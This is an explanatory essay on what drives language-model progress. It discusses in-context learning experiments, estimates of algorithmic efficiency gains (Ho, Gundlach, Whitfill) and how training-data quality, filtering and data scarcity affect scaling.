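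This may not be the whole explanation, because Chan's networks could also memorise labels and Kirsch's mostly couldn't. But it means that parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size, is a poor guide to this ability. It also means that "recurrent networks can't learn in context" is too strong a claim. Kirsch's LSTM reached 25% on new MNIST tasks, well below the Transformer's 74% but above chance.

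The ability to learn from examples may not last when a model can memorise instead. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on the same kind of sequences as Chan's team, but for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long. Every sequence contained matching examples, so the model never needed to memorise anything. Even so, its accuracy on relabelled characters rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving and so did not reveal the decline.

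Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline in its ability to learn from examples, and an 18-layer model peaked lower than a 12-layer one. Singh and colleagues also compared two datasets of 256,000 image-label pairs, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. The dataset with more classes led to a higher peak and a slower decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline. The same kind of penalty reduced the number of tasks that Raventós's models needed, but also made them less accurate.

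Developers now train small language models for a very long time, which could weaken their ability to learn from examples in the prompt. But a model can't memorise the right continuation of every document, as it can the labels for a fixed set of characters, so using context keeps improving its predictions. Qwen3-1.7B still applies new rules from its prompt after such long training, so long training doesn't necessarily destroy the ability, though the model may have been better at it earlier in training.

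### Rules and pictures

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard Transformer to combine newly learned words, which is closer to what people do with language than fitting lines or matching characters. Each training episode had its own randomly generated grammar. The model saw a few made-up instructions, each paired with its meaning, written as a sequence of symbols, and had to carry out a new instruction that combined the same words differently.

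The researchers gave 25 people a test of the same kind, with 14 examples to study and 10 new instructions. People gave the answer the grammar required 80.7% of the time. The model did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers from its probabilities, and 100% of the time when they took its most probable answers. Both model scores come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The model also made some human-like mistakes, such as translating each word into exactly one symbol, but this is less impressive given that its training data deliberately included such mistakes at about the rate people made them.

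The result depended on the training tasks. A model with the same architecture, trained only on questions that repeated one of the study examples, predicted people's answers far worse. For two established benchmarks, Lake and Baroni created extra training tasks by swapping the meanings of words, and error rates fell below 1%. In one of these tests, a model that has seen "jump" only on its own must carry out "jump around right twice and walk thrice". The tests they chose involve new words in familiar kinds of sentence, so success on them doesn't imply that the model can handle new sentence structures.

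*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether many small, carefully chosen image datasets could replace one large one. The researchers trained a Transformer on Meta-Album, a set of 30 image datasets from ten fields such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. In each task, the model received five labelled images from each of five classes and had to classify another image. The Mini version of Meta-Album has 163,200 images, about an eighth as many as ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent on datasets from outside the collection, where guessing would score 20%.

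| Training data | Everyday objects | Birds | Aircraft | Satellite images | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (fewer classes) | 60 | 62 | 29 | 64 | 26 |
| Mini (more classes) | 79 | 89 | 40 | 78 | 31 |
| Extended (same classes as Mini, more images of each) | 76 | 90 | 41 | 79 | 32 |
| ImageNet | 85 | 80 | 38 | 57 | 28 |

Mini beat ImageNet on four of these five datasets. Going from Micro to Mini, which added both classes and images, helped much more than going from Mini to Extended, which added only images of the same classes. Since adding images alone did little, additional classes helped more than additional images.

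This is weaker evidence for small-scale training than it appears, because the Transformer received the photographs as features extracted by a network that had already trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Braccaioli and colleagues got similar relative results with CLIP, another pretrained network, so the comparison between training sets holds up. But little data was enough only for the part of the system that learns from examples, not for the part that recognises what is in a picture. The test datasets were also partly familiar, because the training fields included animals, vehicles and satellite images.

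### Whether task diversity is a kind of scale

These experiments show that a model doesn't need to be very large to learn from examples in its prompt. But in nearly every case, the researchers chose a family of tasks, generated the training data from it and tested the model on the same family or a closely related one, so the results don't show that a small model could learn the range of tasks that a language model can.

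There is a little evidence that training on one task family helps with another. Garg's team trained one model on functions computed by small neural networks, and it could also learn linear functions. Its error on these was 0.05 after 50 examples, whereas least squares needs only 20 to reach zero. This transfer is useful, but both families are numerical functions with the same kind of input. A language model may have to translate in one prompt and complete a table in the next, and it was not given a list of such tasks during training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability to combine new concepts from the prompt can come from practice on related tasks, and that it also appears in large language models. It is less clear why language models have this ability. One suggestion is that some passages of text work like the training episodes in these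 experiments, because the reader has to learn a new idea and then use it.

A defender of scaling can accept all of this and reply that task diversity is a kind of scale. Nobody can write out every task people might want a model to do, but a large enough body of text will contain many of them. The small experiments give this reply some support. Raventós's models needed more tasks as the number of coefficients grew. In Magen and Vardi's proof, the sufficient number of training tasks grows in proportion to k, the number of directions in which the tasks can vary. A broader family therefore needs more tasks, and probably a larger model.

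The reply works only if "scale" means something other than training compute. In their main comparison, Raventós and colleagues kept compute constant by using the same network and the same number of training sequences, 128 million, each time. They varied only the number of distinct tasks, and with more tasks the model went from failing on new ones to solving them almost as well as possible. Increasing compute without adding tasks made models below the threshold worse. More data and more varied data can therefore have opposite effects.

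Diversity can't be the whole explanation for language models either. The GPT-3 models were all trained on the same text, yet the larger ones gained more from examples on several tests. If text behaves like Raventós's regression problems, a larger model should need more varied data before it stops memorising. GPT-3's success would then suggest that web text was already varied enough for a model of its size. This is a guess, because nobody knows how to divide text into tasks and count them.

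A more direct test would be to train small models of a fixed size on a growing number of unrelated task families, with total compute held constant, and see when they stop learning new tasks from the prompt. If that limit rose with model size, the range of tasks a model can learn from the prompt would depend on scale, even though the basic mechanism doesn't.

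## What better architectures and training methods contribute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast training methods have improved. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. It extrapolated this rate to a 22,000-fold reduction between 2014 and 2023, though later accounts often date the reduction from 2012.

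### A trend inferred from published models

Ho and colleagues didn't train old and new models side by side. They collected the reported losses of about 230 models on three standard test texts, along with each model's size, training data and publication date. They then took the Chinchilla formula and let every parameter and token count for more each year:

L = A/(N·e^(gY))^a + B/(D·e^(hY))^b

Y is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The central estimates in the first version were about 0.06 for g and 0.90 for h, which give a doubling time of ln 2/0.96, or roughly 0.7 years. The two rates are much less certain than their sum, because the data fit almost as well if one is higher and the other lower.

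The first version gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. In the final version, Ho and colleagues widened this to a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, halving every 22 months cuts the compute needed by a factor of 30, while halving every 2 months cuts it by an implausible factor of more than 10^16. They never observed even a 10,000-fold reduction between two actual models. When they looked for later models that matched the loss of two earlier ones with less compute, they found halving times of about 12 and 17 months, which would compound to a reduction of between 90-fold and 600-fold over nine years.

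### When better developers choose different amounts of data

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objects that some have better methods than others, and that the resulting error may not average out. Developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much data to use. If those with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes part of the methods' benefit to the data and understates progress in methods. But they might use less data, because they can beat their rivals without more, and then the fit overstates that progress.

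Whitfill simulated positive and negative correlations between data and the quality of methods, using the dates and dataset sizes that Ho's team had collected. A true improvement of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much methods vary between developers, which nobody knows.

Some evidence suggests that Ho's estimated growth rate is too high. The rate is the yearly improvement divided by the fitted exponent for data. Ho's exponent is 0.04, while the corrected Chinchilla fit, based on experiments that held methods fixed, has 0.37. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is therefore that the rate is about nine times too high. Because growth compounds, dividing it by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold saving to a threefold one.

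Whitfill doesn't treat this as a firm correction, because the exponents could differ for other reasons. Most of Anson Ho's models, for example, fall in a range of compute where Kaplan's and Chinchilla's laws have similar slopes. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks compute requirements fall several-fold each year, partly because other approaches give similar rates.

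### Reversing changes one at a time

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
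|---|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's computation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, which doesn't | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

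Combining these changes gave a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would predict. The team also built a "retro" Transformer with an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplication. Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold gain.

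The second result is hardly independent of the first. The step from the LSTM to the retro Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both the predicted and the measured total, so all of the shortfall comes from the same four later changes. The size of the shortfall also depends on how the gains are measured. Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives a joint gain of 2.7 for those four changes, much closer to 3.55.

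By contrast, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the gains multiplied almost perfectly. They added layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention to a plain 50-million-parameter model. The combined gain was 3.5, close to the 3.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Sanderson's team added new parts to a plain design, while Gundlach's team put old parts into a modern one. An old part may work worse in a modern design than in its original one because the other components were chosen to suit its replacement.

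Even with generous allowances, these small-scale gains fall far short of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their factor of 7.9 by rough estimates from other research: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### The widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers

Some changes might save much more compute in large models than in small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers ranging from 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs ranging from 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each type.

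The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The second figure appears to involve some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP to train, while the fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs close to 10^18 to reach 4.4. The Transformer's advantage still clearly grows as the target loss falls, because its scaling exponent is larger.

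The benefit of the later changes to the Transformer barely depended on scale. The retro version had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the modern version's advantage over it rises by only about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. Switching between SGD and AdamW also barely changed the exponent.

Results from Sanderson and colleagues suggest that some of these gains may shrink as models grow. Their three additions produced a gain of 3.5 in the 50-million-parameter model but only 1.8 in the 110-million-parameter one. They had classed such changes as equally helpful at all scales. But each run covered only about a twelfth of the usual training, so the gains might look different in fully trained models.

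Estimates of the Transformer's benefit at larger scales vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20- to 50-fold, based on the original translation experiments. In those, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimated only 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. But their formula lowers the Transformer's loss by a fixed percentage and gives every architecture the same exponents, so it can hardly represent an advantage that grows with scale.

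### What the Chinchilla split saved

A method that doesn't change the architecture can also become more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute developers would have wasted by following Kaplan's advice on model size, assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's advice leads to a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The original Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.22 for this model. With the best split between parameters and tokens, a run of 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP would reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute. By the same calculation, the best split reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 18 at 10^24 FLOP, but makes almost no difference at 10^19 FLOP, where the two recipes nearly agree.

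The true saving was probably smaller. Using the corrected constants reduces the estimate from 3.7 to about 2.4. Developers also didn't follow Kaplan's advice exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipe many models used. Under the original formula, GPT-3's actual split between model size and training data required about 3 times as much compute as the optimal split, whereas strictly following Kaplan's advice would have required about 11 times as much. Under the corrected formula, the actual split required only about 1.6 times as much.

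### Where the 3,360-fold gain comes from

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. There they estimate that methods introduced since the LSTM save a factor of 3,360. Since the contributions multiply, the natural way to divide the total is by logarithms, which add:

| Change | Factor | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
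|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total gain on a log scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 is roughly the 1.33 measured for the later Transformer changes multiplied by the 2 assumed for mixture-of-experts. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers, untested methods or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

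Many accounts quote different figures because they rely on an earlier version of the paper, in which Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930 for 2023. A summary they published, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes 91% of the gains to the two changes, but at the higher compute level of 2025.

### How much weight the decomposition can bear

The extrapolation is the study's weakest part. Anson Ho objected that it extends results from tiny models over about five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. If an LSTM needs over a thousand times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it needs more than 10^25 FLOP, which is at least a hundred million times the compute used for the largest LSTM in the experiment.

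Small errors in the slopes therefore have large effects on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, so the conclusion that a few changes dominate is more robust than the figure of 3,360.

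The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent. For example, removing dropout, a technique for preventing memorisation, cut one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the other hand, the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which could have helped the LSTM, since Transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages.

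The experiments also left out much of what developers have improved, including post-training and anything introduced after 2023. The team didn't test training data either, and their total includes no gain from it. Anson Ho notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

Other critics think *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* underestimates the gain from mixture-of-experts. Forethought cites two scaling studies, one that found a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20x at 10^20. In both, the gain increased with compute. A reader replying to the paper suggested that estimates come out low because a mixture-of-experts model needs more tokens per active parameter than an ordinary one, so a comparison that gives both the same ratio hides part of its advantage.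 Replacing the paper's assumed 2x with 7x would raise the total gain to about 12,000x and the scale-dependent share to about 97%, which would strengthen the paper's main conclusion even though it contradicts one of the inputs.

Another reader pointed out that two large changes are too few to predict the effect of a third. The history is consistent with a long wait for the next large change, but also with a single discovery that matters more than everything since the Transformer.

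In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) largely accepts the account and guesses that all other improvements to architectures and optimizers since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10. As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster code and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these guesses so that they multiply to 600, so they show only that the account is consistent with nanochat's cost.

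### Why the credit may not divide cleanly

Cunningham and colleagues used invented formulas to show that the split of credit for progress between methods and compute can depend on which improved first. The curves fitted to measurements of the LSTM and the retro Transformer show the same dependence. For example, a developer might start with an LSTM trained on 10^16 FLOP and end with a Transformer trained on 10^22 FLOP.

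| Order of changes | Gain from the Transformer | Gain from added compute | Transformer's share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer first | about 14 | about 92 million | 13% |
| Compute first | about 1,300 | 1 million | 34% |

Both routes end with the same model, equivalent to an LSTM trained with about 1.3 billion times the original compute. The Transformer accounts for more of the gain in the second row because the developer switches to it at a scale where it helps more. In the first row, that extra benefit counts as a return on compute. Switching to the Transformer is equivalent to multiplying compute by only 14 at the original scale, but by 1,300 at the final scale.

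Averaging over the possible orders gives a single number, here about 23%. Ho and colleagues used this approach, known as Shapley values, to estimate that compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in their models. The average is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but it doesn't predict what would have happened without one of the two factors.

Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress at constant compute would have been slow after that.

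The choice of reference model matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the method, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. It doesn't grow compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they assume a constant twofold gain over that model. Ho's trend can therefore continue for years without new methods, as long as training runs keep growing.

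This supports part of the case for scale, since much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions probably came from a few whose benefits grew with scale. But it also counts against "scale alone", because on these estimates a developer who had only scaled up LSTMs would have needed over a thousand times the compute to match an early Transformer at 10^22 FLOP.

### Improvements that save no arithmetic

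FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing the FLOP required. Chips can often do arithmetic faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so FlashAttention calculates attention in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. In the 110-million-parameter model that Sanderson and colleagues trained, it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320. Its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00, because the model still needed the same number of training steps.

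Besides needing fewer FLOP, the Transformer can also process all the tokens in a passage at once during training, whereas an LSTM has to finish each token before starting the next. So a developer might not have been able to complete a 10^25 FLOP LSTM run in a reasonable time, even with enough chips.

Stability also matters, because a training method that needs little compute in theory is of little use if large runs fail. The measured gain from AdamW over SGD was only 1.67, but Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128.

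Some methods make training less efficient but speed up text generation. Multi-query attention lets the attention heads share part of their stored information. In the 50-million-parameter model, it had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67, where any value below 1 means less efficient training. But in its original tests, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

Improvements in hardware utilisation are easy to count twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company that buys more chips and sees utilisation drop from 60% to 40% of capacity, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company could record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, or it could record only the additional compute, since utilisation ended where it began. If it records the improvement and also counts the new chips at 60% utilisation, it counts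 the same gain twice.

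## What better training data contributes

Estimates of progress in training methods usually include any improvement that compute can't explain. That remainder includes the effect of better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of their experiments. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suggests that better data might account for most of the remainder, but Fogelson, who co-wrote the Gundlach study, says the team doesn't claim that data must account for the improvement their experiments left unexplained.

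### From web pages to training text

Most training text starts as raw web pages, often from a public archive called Common Crawl. Developers can improve on it in several ways:

| Step | What developers do | How it could save compute |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Separate a page's text from its menus, adverts and code | The model spends less training on clutter |
| Deduplication | Remove copies and near-copies | The model doesn't study the same passage many times |
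| Filtering | Drop pages that look like spam or that a classifier rates as poor | More of each token budget goes to useful text |
| Mixing | Choose the proportions of web pages, code, books and so on | Rare but useful subjects get enough training |
| Rewriting | Have a language model restate a page more clearly | The same facts become easier to learn |
| Synthetic text | Have a language model write new documents, such as textbook chapters | The model gets practice that the web rarely offers |
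| Distillation | Train a model on the outputs of a stronger one | The model learns from results that took more compute to reach |

If only one page in ten helps with a task, a perfect filter would let the model train on the same useful text with a tenth of the compute, as long as the useful pages didn't run out. Real filters discard a great deal of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several to a sample of Common Crawl. A filter for English kept 28% of the tokens. A standard set of cleaning rules called RefinedWeb kept 13%, and DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2%.

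### Seven model recipes and seven text collections

In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers trained models using different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a classifier predicted would improve a model. Every model used the same tokenizer and passage length. At each of five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, the researchers looked for the best way to split compute between model size and the amount of training data.

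Models trained on different data collections couldn't be compared by loss, because each collection poses a different prediction problem. The comparison instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and the improvement in model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute.

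Multiplying these gives about 44. But when the researchers measured both improvements together, they found a 1.57-fold gain per year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. That yearly gain is also well below the roughly threefold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

This can be consistent with the researchers' other finding, that the effects of data and recipe are mostly independent, because they tested independence on benchmark scores and not on compute savings. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations and fitted a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each collection. It explained 88% of the variation in scores. Compute savings would multiply in the same way only if each tenfold increase in compute also added the same number of points, and score curves usually bend. The 88% also describes the whole grid, with one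 training run per combination, so the effects of the newest recipe and newest collection could overlap considerably without lowering it much.

The overlap affects how much of the gain can be attributed to data. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and collection, switching to the new data first gives a gain of 12.0 times, which the new recipe then multiplies by only about 1.25. Switching to the new recipe first gives a gain of 3.7 times, which the new data then multiplies by about 4. Data's share of the total, in logarithms, is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second. Data therefore contributed at least half of the gain in either order, a safer conclusion than the headline comparison of 12.0 with 3.7.

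The experiment probably understates what better models contribute at large scale. Its largest compute budget was less than 1/50,000 of Chinchilla's, so it doesn't measure improvements that mainly keep very large runs stable. It also leaves out the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, because every recipe used a Transformer.

The factor of 12.0 may also overstate the general value of the newer text. The Pile, a collection from 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because such material helps little with English multiple-choice questions. If so, the factor partly measures how well each collection suits those questions.

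### The case that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Some practitioners argue that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Their main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. They credit its training text, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. Llama 2 might still be better at things nobody measures, such as predicting obscure forum posts from 2008. They also cite the revenues of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which are around a billion dollars each and apparently come mostly from AI developers who want expert-written questions and worked answers.

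The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text quality, because training a model of a given size on more text also takes more compute. The 2026 experiment followed a proposed remedy, training old and new model designs on old and new data with compute held fixed. Its results support the argument about data, but only for pretraining at small scale. The experiment didn't cover expert-written answers or reinforcement learning, which the argument's supporters think account for much of the recent progress. They accept that reinforcement learning involved real advances in method, although it also depends on having suitable practice problems.

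People also disagree about what counts as progress. If developers improve scores by collecting practice material for each kind of test, they may make models more useful without making them better at learning anything new.

### What cleaning does to the scaling law

Better text could lower the constants in the Chinchilla formula or raise its exponents. Higher exponents would make its compute-equivalent gain grow with scale.

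Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fitted the formula to models trained on 23 versions of Common Crawl, a suite they call QualityPajama. They made 14 versions by filtering and nine by having a language model rewrite pages. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results as they added filters one after another. The last two rows are alternatives, each applied to the text in the third row.

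| Filter added | Parameter exponent a | Data exponent b | Data constant B | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (starting point) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1,537 | 0.12 |
| Remove offensive pages | 0.44 | 0.18 | 643 | 0.13 |
| Remove code and filler text | 0.39 | 0.17 | 442 | 0.12 |
| Remove exact copies | 0.34 | 0.16 | 157 | 0.11 |
| Keep only pages with a high PageRank | 0.30 | 0.16 | 210 | 0.10 |

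Every filter changed both the constants and the exponents, but the changes in the two exponents largely cancelled out, so the rate at which loss falls with compute hardly changed. For example, after the team removed offensive pages, loss fell faster with more parameters but more slowly with more data. Removing exact copies made both exponents slightly worse but helped by reducing the constants.

The filters had a much larger effect on how developers should divide compute between model size and training tokens. At the scale of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, the best number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between versions of the training data.

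Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact copies left 83% of the text and cut the training compute needed by a factor of 100. That factor is doubtful because it conflicts with their other results. They also report that training on text without near-copies needs 10 times less compute than training on text without exact copies, and 300 times less than training on the original text. Together, those two figures imply that removing exact copies cuts compute by a factor of 30. Their published constants imply a factor of roughly 15 at 10^24 FLOP, rising to 100 only near 10^29 FLOP.

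Much of that rise comes from the fitted irreducible loss, which drops from 0.50 to an implausible 0.05 once duplicates are removed. The team acknowledges that 59% of its fits gave a value below 0.1. Across the filtered versions, larger exponents also came with larger constants, as happens when a change in one can offset a change in the other and barely alter the curve. The team says a more stable fitting method recovered the same broad trends, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size.

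The best version also depended on compute. One comparison mixed original text with pages that a language model had rewritten as questions and answers. The fitted formulas give a loss of about 2.9 at 10^21 FLOP for a mixture of two thirds rewritten and one third original text, compared with 3.1 for the reverse mixture. The reverse mixture has a lower fitted minimum loss, so it becomes the better one somewhere around 10^24 FLOP. The runs used for the fit were far smaller, so the crossing point could easily be wrong. Still, a developer who compared the mixtures only in small experiments might pick the one that does worse at large scale.

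PageRank scores a page by the links that lead to it. Pages with higher scores were better on average, but keeping only those pages gave no improvement over keeping every page.

### When filtering stops paying

A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, so experiments on small models may overstate how much filtering helps a large one. Mohri and colleagues tested this by training models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on raw Common Crawl and on filtered versions of it. In the main comparison, they started from 670 million raw tokens and made as many passes through each version as were useful.

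At low compute, the raw text gave the worst results. But once models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training, it gave better results than all five filtered versions. With the 15-million-parameter model, the raw text showed no sign of overtaking most of the filtered versions.

Large models even benefited from text that looked useless. Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words to the training data, and with enough training these lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model, even when there were twice as many shuffled tokens as real ones. A shuffled sentence about Paris still shows that "Paris" and "France" go together. The team also proved, for a very simple linear network, that different kinds of text compete for capacity when the network is small but don't interfere when it is large enough. But a model trained on many statements that Copenhagen is the capital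 of France will presumably learn this falsehood, although the team found few such contradictions in a small check of web pages.

However, raw text gives better results than filtered text only with a lot of compute. Before raw text outperformed RefinedWeb, a model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would become the better choice at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs so far, and the estimate extends the trend to 24,000 times more text than they tested. For now, their results support continuing to filter, but less strictly as runs grow.

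In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao found that strictly filtering the training data made a GPT-style model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that because a filter selects for signs of quality, filtering too strictly favours pages with those signs over pages that are actually good.

Strict filtering also forces developers to repeat the data that remains. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through a RefinedWeb collection ten times as large, keeping the total amount of training the same. Repeating the more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline gave better results at every compute budget they tried, but only after they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising.

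A 12.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.489 after ten passes through the same text at the usual weight decay, and 0.523 at double that. It scored 0.550 when trained on a single pass through ten times as much text of equal quality. Repetition therefore lowered the score, but by less than using worse text did. The stricter collection lost its advantage when it had too few tokens for the size of the model.

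These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues. Fang's team held compute fixed, which favours good text, while Mohri's team increased it until models could learn little more from the good text. Fang and colleagues themselves expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, the larger collection will work better if developers repeat it a couple of times.

### How long the text will last

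Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, reports that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute quadruples.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 41 trillion tokens, or nearly 11 passes through the 3.8 trillion tokens in the full DCLM-Baseline collection. If compute quadruples each year, the number of tokens needed doubles each year and would exceed 240 trillion in under three years. Developers who train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter would reach that number sooner.

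### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute. They first tried making more passes over the data and training larger models. Beyond a certain point, both made results worse because the models memorised the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Increasing weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual value fixed this. Loss then fell steadily with model size, up to the largest size tested. Averaging the predictions of several models, each trained from different random starting weights, lowered the loss further.

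The table shows the loss the team predicts each recipe would approach with unlimited compute, and how many times more data the standard recipe would need to match that loss.

| Recipe | Loss | Data saving in the limit | Data saving actually achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, at its best size | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay, larger models | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times, with one 1.4B model |
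| Strong weight decay, larger models and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times, with five 1.4B models |

The widely quoted figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The factor of 3.75 is a measurement, but going by the team's settings, the five models took nearly 50 times the training compute of the best standard model.

When training text was limited, adding compute to the standard training method eventually made models worse. The same compute helped once researchers changed the method, mainly by adjusting a setting that developers usually leave alone.

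Running the ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but distillation avoids most of it. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

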